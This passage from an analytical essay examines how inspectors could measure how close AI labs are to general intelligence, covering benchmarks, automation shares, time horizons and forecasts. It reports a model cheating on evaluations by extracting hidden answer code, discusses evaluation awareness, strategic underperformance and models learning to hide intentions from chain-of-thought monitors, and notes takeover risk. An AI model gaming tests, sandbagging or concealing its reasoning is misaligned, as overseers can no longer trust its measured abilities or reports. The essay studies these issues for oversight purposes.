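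But the number is a poor measure of how much capability is still missing. Pachocki suggests that perplexity could provide a shared benchmark for general intelligence, yet he also writes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which values, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. So no one can say which value would count as AGI. He adds that some unknown share of the data is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. Near the lowest achievable value, a large improvement in the model might change the number only slightly.

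Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models good. Reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's answers but doesn't lower its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. An inspector who tracked only perplexity during that time would have reported that OpenAI had stalled, even though it had learned to build reasoning models.

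Comparing labs is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its internal code. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens and got permission to use OpenAI's test data. Zvi quotes Microsoft's result of 0.819 for the base model of MAI-2. Microsoft considers this roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A government could compare all labs directly by writing a secret test set and measuring error per character instead of per token.

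OpenAI's curve steepens sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation. For Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The two companies may differ, or Pachocki and METR may be explaining similar events differently. An inspector who could see both companies' records would have a fair chance of finding out which.

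### How a lab divides its computing power

A lab has to divide its chips among training the next model, running experiments, serving customers and running AI for its own staff. How it divides them shows its priorities. If it turned customers away to give its research agents more chips, its managers would have to be quite confident in those agents.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that labs report what share of their internal AI use goes to internally deployed models. It cites *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan and colleagues, for the idea that shifts of computing power and staff towards internal use can indicate how quickly a lab is automating its research. It also notes that giving a model more computing power while it works can raise its abilities well above what its training would suggest. An inspector who knew only the size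 of the training run would underestimate such a model.

OpenAI's figures show how inspecting only part of a lab's work can mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, when the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons. An inspector assigned only to Astra might have reported that OpenAI had slowed down dramatically. But researchers moved their work to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

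Spending on AI agents is also easy to misread. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth were using at least $23,000 worth. These figures use customer prices, so they overstate OpenAI's own costs. They also measure only how much researchers use agents, so a researcher who runs 16 agents instead of one raises the figure 16-fold even if the idea being tested is bad.

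### Anthropic's measure of research automation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic has since published the best-known figure of this kind. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At this level of automation, which Anthropic calls AL4, people still supervise the work.

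Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is understandable because people could hardly read every research task at the company. But the ratings might reflect Anthropic's assumptions about what counts as leading, or be too high for work done by another copy of the same model.

In the same post, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. So by its own count, a quarter of the work had been transferred without the company's overall speed clearly doubling. METR's November report doesn't fit well with this. Part of the difference may be timing, because Anthropic finished training Model 4 around or after the date of its post, and a doubling has to last a while before a company can call it sustained. Anthropic may also have been too cautious. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that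 METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### An audit of the 26% figure

Suppose the official wants to check Anthropic's figure. She gets a list of all the research tasks the figure is based on and picks 200 at random. Two engineers who don't work for Anthropic read the records of each task and decide whether Claude led it, using Anthropic's definition. They find that Claude led 52 of the 200, or 26%.

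A different 200 tasks would have given a slightly different answer. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percentage points either way. So the true share is probably between 20% and 32%. If it were really 10%, the engineers would have expected to find about 20 such tasks, and would almost never have found 52. The official can therefore tell her minister that Anthropic's models didn't grossly inflate the count. To halve the margin she would need four times as many tasks, which is probably not worth the trouble. She would do better to spend the time on 200 tasks from February, to check that the share really rose.

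None of this tests the definition of "leading". Suppose that in 26 of the 52 tasks, a researcher chose the question, rejected Claude's first two plans and let it carry out the third. Anthropic could reasonably say that Claude led those tasks, since it wrote the plan and did all the work. An official with a stricter definition would say that the researcher led them, and would put Claude's share at 13%, with a margin of about 5 points. Both would have counted correctly, and a sample of 10,000 tasks would make each figure more precise without resolving the disagreement.

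Claude's share of the work also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If each task that Claude led would take a person one hour, and each of the others would take five, then 26% of the tasks would amount to only 7% of the hours. And if people still choose what the whole company works on, that may be the most valuable part of the research, even if it takes a tiny share of the hours. The official should ask for the share of tasks, the share of working time, and a list of the decisions that people never hand over.

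### OpenAI's research intern and its November update

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, by which it means an AI that works under people's direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The same post shows how much help the intern needed. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few-day ones in OpenAI's definition, so the figure doesn't directly test the claim. An AI system graded the tasks, as at Anthropic, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

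However, some of the evidence in the post would be hard to distort by accident. Staff were asking fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and a team that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments had stopped because attendance was falling. Nobody designed these records to measure AI progress, so they are a useful check on measures designed for that purpose. An inspector could look for many more records like these.

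In November OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it had risen from 13% to 35%. The results varied widely with the kind of work, as the post and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) report:

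| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks writing serving code, and do no other work, their overall success rate is 36% when monitoring is a fifth of their tasks and 57% when it is three fifths. Researchers could also have handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, in which case the published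 figures understate the improvement. An inspector could settle this fairly easily by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks.

The update also examined where ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the update, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a few people, but they may be more useful than the success rates for judging how close a lab is to general intelligence, because a shortage of good ideas is one of the things most likely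 to hold a lab back.

### Why automation may not bring much acceleration

In May, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday per researcher each day. By October they did 5.7 workdays, or 11 times as much. Progress in the models themselves looks much steadier. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of the agents' work this autumn, which may not show up until the next models are ready, but it is still a reason not to treat agent hours as progress.

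The fullest sceptical case from this kind of data is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author. It compares OpenAI's and Google's records of real work with forecasts based on benchmarks. In one of its tests, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group, would predict. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and most real work is messier.

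Naam is surely right that success on tidy tasks overstates what agents can do on untidy ones. His evidence on growth is weaker, because if researchers kept giving better agents harder tasks, the measured length would rise slowly even while the agents improved quickly. He also made little use of data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Anthropic hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The two sides are partly arguing from different companies' records, so someone who could read both sets would be much better placed to judge than either side.

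In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam asked whether AI that improves AI could set off runaway progress. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. In a simplified model, an improvement of one unit speeds up research enough to produce a further *r* units, which produce *r*² more, and so on. If *r* reaches one, the total grows without limit. If *r* is less than one, the total is 1/(1 − *r*). A loop five to ten times too weak has an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it would add only 11% to 25% to the original improvement.

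On this account, an inspector should try to estimate *r* repeatedly, because it might change with each model. Naam says that he could well be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI. METR's finding also suggests that his estimate may be too low. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI is contributing far more than a 25% boost. But that boost isn't the same as *r*, since agents can speed up research a great deal even as each further improvement gets harder to find.

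The best independent test of whether agents can do research themselves is a small one that Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers and had the people who wrote those papers review the results. The reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. The test was somewhat biased against the agents, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

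Still, an inspector would do well to borrow this method. A frontier lab has many finished projects that it hasn't published, and researchers who know how they turned out. She could pick ten of them, give the questions to the newest internal model and a new employee, and have the researchers grade the work without knowing which was which. If the model did as well as the employee, she would have learned something she couldn't learn from a count of tasks.

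### What researchers want labs to disclose

Much of this evidence doesn't require a visit. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sets out specific questions for labs to answer, and several of them bear on proximity:

- How do internal models score on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research?
- In which areas are they much more capable than the public models?
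- What kinds of work do they do, and do they usually run without guidance for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how?

Labs would update the benchmark scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. They would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

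The question about running without guidance is probably the most useful one for the official, because a change from minutes to days would be hard to explain away. The question about human review is more ambiguous. A lab might review fewer changes because its models have become reliable, or because its staff are in a hurry. Benchmark scores will become less useful to her over time, since the paper warns that the strongest models may be close to the maximum on the tests it recommends. An inspector could add to the lab's answers by checking them and asking follow-up questions when one was odd.

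### Research plans

A lab's plans show what its researchers think is missing. If three of its best teams are working on long-term memory, they presumably haven't solved it. If the plan for next year is almost entirely to make a working method bigger and cheaper, they may believe they have most of what they need. An inspector could also read the lab's timelines, which can differ from what executives say in public. After Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing, as quoted by Zvi, that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

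A lab's plans can be too optimistic, because managers set ambitious dates to motivate people and researchers who want chips for a project have reason to promise a lot from it. The inspector can correct for this by also asking for old plans. If a lab predicted in 2025 what its models would score in 2026, she can compare those predictions with the results and adjust the new ones. Anthropic gave METR forecasts for a future model, which someone could check in the same way once the model exists. If a lab has been right several times in a row, its next forecast should be taken seriously. OpenAI declared its research intern ready in the month it had promised, but it also defined what counted as a research intern and measured whether its system qualified.

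### Interviews with staff

Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they were without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR had similarly criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, and had pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

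Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, research as a whole may speed up much less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and staff spend five doing work that AI can speed up and five waiting for experiments to finish. If they do that work 12 times as fast, it takes about two working days. The project still takes nearly five and a half weeks, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. That happens to be close to METR's estimate for Anthropic as a whole, although the real company is far more complicated than this example.

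OpenAI surveyed 101 of its staff about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This is a better question than asking for a multiple, because people find it easier to say what they would trade than to calculate one. But the trade was hypothetical, so the staff did not have to give up what they offered.

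An inspector would learn more by asking staff about particular events than by asking how much faster AI makes them, which invites a guess. If she asks who thought of the change that fixed last month's training run, she can look for the answer in that week's messages. Interviews are also the quickest way to find out which records are worth reading, but they are a poor way to get a single number for the speedup, even from the people who know most. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said after METR's report that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

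### How much weight Paul Christiano's testimony can bear

Few people are better placed to give an overall impression than Paul Christiano, who has been both the government's evaluator and an overseer of a lab. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods behind ChatGPT. He led safety work at the American centre now called CAISSI between 2024 and 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee.

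In three public lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he argued that AI will probably start to automate AI research, as it has begun to automate mathematics, and that models will therefore improve much faster within a year or two. He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems take control from people within three years. He said the field's direction over the previous three to six months was extremely alarming to people who follow it closely.

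Christiano said that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases can supply a probability of AI takeover, and that any figure, including his own, is somebody's subjective opinion. He was also speaking mainly about danger, and a minister could accept everything he said about it and still not know how far OpenAI's newest model is from doing most people's jobs.

His positions probably help less than they seem to. He presumably can't share confidential material from the agency or the board in a public lecture, so the audience can't examine any of it that his conclusions may rest on. A board member's warning that labs should probably slow down doesn't obviously serve OpenAI's commercial interests, which counts in his favour. But he has worked on the dangers of AI for many years and might have given a similar warning on public evidence alone.

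Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will greatly accelerate research within two years. He guesses that Christiano would be 90% likely to give such a lecture if that were true and 60% likely if it weren't. The lecture should then raise his estimate to about 39%. An internal record that was three times as likely to exist if the acceleration were coming as if it weren't would raise his estimate from 30% to about 56%. If Christiano could tell an inspector in confidence which records had alarmed him, she could read them.

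## Why even full access leaves the verdict uncertain

Even if a lab hides nothing, gives an inspector every record she asks for, and answers all her questions honestly, it may not be able to tell her how close it is to general intelligence, because it may not know.

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest real case. METR believed that the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. According to a passage quoted by Zvi, METR's view of what might hold progress back changed several times as it received more detailed information. NDTV's *Anthropic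 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. With other reasonable choices of analysis, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations for that gap were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the data quite well.

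A verdict can depend on differences much smaller than these. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the research speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so an official who must say whether a lab has doubled its pace may give a nearly arbitrary answer.

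Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that reviewers get a clearer picture the more access they have (ETV Bharat). He is surely right, but even with full access, some uncertainty would remain from the tests themselves and from using their results to make forecasts.

### Scores depend on the set-up

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day and differed because of the supporting software. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting:

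| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. These changes made far more difference than the reasoning setting did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

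ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the software its maker designed for it. An inspector needs the standard result to compare two labs and the adapter result to learn what OpenAI can do with Astra.

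Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. On the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Many outlets made the gap look like about 13 times by comparing Sol's 7.8% on that harness with Astra's 99.9% on a different one. The Next Web admits that it published this faulty comparison.

### Finding a model's best performance

Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI's staff, since the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

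The basic problem of elicitation is that a lab can be wrong about what its own model can do until somebody finds the right set-up. Evaluators try better software, clearer instructions, more computing time, more attempts and extra training on similar tasks. If the model succeeds without cheating, they know it can do the task, but if it fails, they know only that nothing they tried worked.

Even with a fixed set-up, failures are weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a lab that could recognise a good answer could run the task 100 times and almost certainly get one.

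An inspector can therefore say with some confidence what a model can do at a minimum. The minister also wants to know what it can't do, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The inspector could reduce the problem by letting the lab's best engineers choose the set-up and by spending as much per task as the lab does on its own research. But she would have to watch how much of the thinking the engineers did, because software written for one particular game may contain much of the solution. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up where it could execute its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for itself. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

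### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model might underperform if it has learned that high scores bring restrictions. It might also perform or behave better than it would on routine work for a customer.

METR noticed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment during the tests, but this doesn't show that the model underperformed (METR). To check an earlier model, GPT-5, METR had an AI review the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

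This method works only while a model's written reasoning is a good guide to what it is doing. METR was reassured that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach models to hide their intentions. It was also reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, an inspector who finds no sign that a model is holding back couldn't be sure whether it is showing its full ability or has learned to hide that it isn't.

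METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't settle this, because it takes deep access to a company's internal systems. Apollo Research's 2026 plan for its pilot at OpenAI, described earlier, depends on such access. An inspector with similar access could mix some test tasks into the lab's normal workload and also present the same tasks openly as a test. If the model did equally well both times, she could worry less. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, but they can't yet interpret that activity well enough to certify that a model is doing its best.

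### Hard tests soon stop being useful

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI gives the score as 98%. Between the two tests, Epoch corrected some faulty problems and removed others, cutting the set from 50 to 43, but these changes can explain at most a small part of the rise.

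A government that had chosen this test in 2025 would now need another, because two models that both score 98% may differ greatly in ability, a difference the test can't detect. The rise in scores is also a poor measure of how fast models are improving. If all the problems are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take a model from solving almost none to solving almost all.

The same thing happened with a test of how well models do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra scored close to the maximum. It estimated that the tasks Astra can do half the time take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Earlier work with the same tasks, using data up to April 2026, had forecast 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes in September 2026.

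Evaluators can write harder tests, but this takes longer as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". To find out how long a task takes a person, somebody has to do it. An agency that timed three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would need five years of skilled labour. It could hire 60 people and finish in a month, but the labs now release new models every few months, so the agency might soon have to start again.

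### Three time horizons for one model

A time horizon tries to avoid percentages that run out at 100. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and *k* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

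When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
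|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

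Each rule has a flaw. Counting every theft as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have been able to work out an answer it stole. Counting thefts as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, the ones that could have shown how far Sol's ability reached. METR called none of the three numbers robust.

It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was sensible for a safety review, but relying on the trend would be risky for an inspector, because part of her job would be to find out whether the trend had changed.

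With full access, the inspector could have the bugs fixed and run the tasks again. But METR warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so she would have to check that her new wording hadn't also made the tasks easier.

### Half the time or four times in five

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *k* is 1, and a sixteenth if *k* is 0.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The chart that Naam reproduces shows an 80% horizon of about four hours.

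Which success rate the minister should care about depends on how easily people can spot a failure. If a program can check a mathematical proof, a model that succeeds half the time is excellent, because four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct proof. If the model has to get five steps right in a row and nobody checks them, a 50% success rate per step means it will finish correctly only 3% of the time. At 80% per step, it will finish correctly 33% of the time, so even 80% is far too low for much unsupervised work.

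The difference is larger on real work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on such work was probably around two hours. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, which would be nearly nine hours.

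Part of that gap comes from whose time the evaluators count. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's estimates presumably assume somebody closer to the expert. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is about threefold, which might be expected because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. "16 minutes" and "nine hours" therefore contradict each other much less than they seem to, though Naam is right that ministers shouldn't take the benchmark figure as the length of job they can hand to an AI.

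Growth in time horizons is easier to measure than their length, but both are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same.

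Doublings of the time horizon also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore needn't mean steady progress.

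### Work that needs judgement

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and these are the easiest tasks for labs to train models on. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

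An inspector who tested a lab's models only on programming and mathematics could easily conclude that the lab was close to general intelligence. The models' poor results on judgement would make it seem further away, but those results could improve quickly, as the mathematics results did. An inspector can't tell from one set of results whether they will.

A government could commission a larger version of the test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), in which agents attempted unpublished research questions. The main test used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Stronger models have come out since, so the finding needs updating.

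An inspector who ran such a test on a lab's own projects should choose ones completed after the model's training data ends, since a lab may train its models on its own code and documents, which could contain the answers. She should also decide in advance what counts as success. If the original researchers accepted 3 papers out of 10, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The minister would learn that the model sometimes does acceptable research, but not whether it does so rarely or routinely. Narrowing the range much would take dozens of projects and a lot of senior researchers' time.

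### From a score to a date

Suppose the minister asks when an AI will be able to do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, half the time. If the current horizon is *h* hours and it doubles every *D* days, the wait in days is

*D* × log₂(167 / *h*)

The starting point could be 11.3 or 71 hours, depending on how METR treats Sol's cheating. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

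From 11.3 hours, the horizon has to double 3.9 times. At 196 days each, that takes 762 days, or about 25 months. From 71 hours it has to double only 1.2 times, which at 89 days each takes 110 days, or under four months. The other combinations fall in between:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 25 months | 17 months | 11 months |
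| 71 hours | 8 months | 5 months | Under 4 months |

This is only an illustration, because METR considers neither starting point reliable. But all six answers use published figures for one model. Counted from METR's June 2026 report, the longest wait ends in July 2028, and the shortest is already over. If METR had counted cheating as success, there would have been no wait.

An inspector could narrow the range by repairing the tests, which would give her a better starting point, and by running them on the lab's old checkpoints, which would give her a better recent doubling time. But she couldn't observe whether the pace will last. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of labs' computing power. The inspector could at least look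 up that share to see whether the predicted cause of a slowdown was present.

Being able to complete month-long tasks isn't general intelligence either, and nobody knows what task length would qualify. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, used time horizons to forecast when a lab would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. They also said that people disagree strongly about whether the doubling of time horizons will speed up, which can change the predictions enormously.

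Kokotajlo had earlier cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He may have been right, but he was making a judgement about what programming requires, and he made it after seeing a public model. Another forecaster with the same test results could have kept the requirement at three years.

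### Forecasters who differ by decades

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AGI in 2050 if it comes this century.

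Some of that 23-year gap exists because they are predicting different things. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still think that meeting this standard will take longer. But two more decades would be a strange prediction if AI researchers better than any human were working on whatever was missing. So most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about how AI will develop.

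The forecasters also had different evidence. The institute ran its survey in April and May, months before METR reported on Anthropic, while the AI Futures Project revised its forecast because of that report. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Inside evidence therefore shifted the group's forecasts by perhaps a year or two, and it might shift the institute's panel further, since the panel started from a much later date.

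METR's result didn't change everyone's views much. Zvi had already expected something like it and made only minor changes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is much more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

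Full access could help settle whether AI or spending caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suspect it was spending. The answer would matter a great deal to a forecaster who expects general intelligence in 2050 because he thinks AI barely speeds up research. It would matter much less to one who accepts that research is speeding up but expects AI to struggle for decades with work that can't be graded automatically.

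Before visiting a lab, the inspector could ask forecasters from both camps what they would expect her to find there if they were right. The AI Futures Project might predict that agents will soon choose good research questions without help, and a sceptic might predict that they will keep failing at this even as they get better at programming. If both sides agreed on a record that would test their predictions against each other, she could read it, and at least one side should then change its forecast. If they couldn't name one, inspecting the lab would be unlikely to bring them closer together.

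## What an inspected lab can leave out

A lab can mislead an inspector without lying. It can answer all her questions truthfully, show her a real model with its real scores, and never mention a stronger model on another cluster. It can also show her the one project that worked and leave out the nine that failed.

### Correctness and completeness

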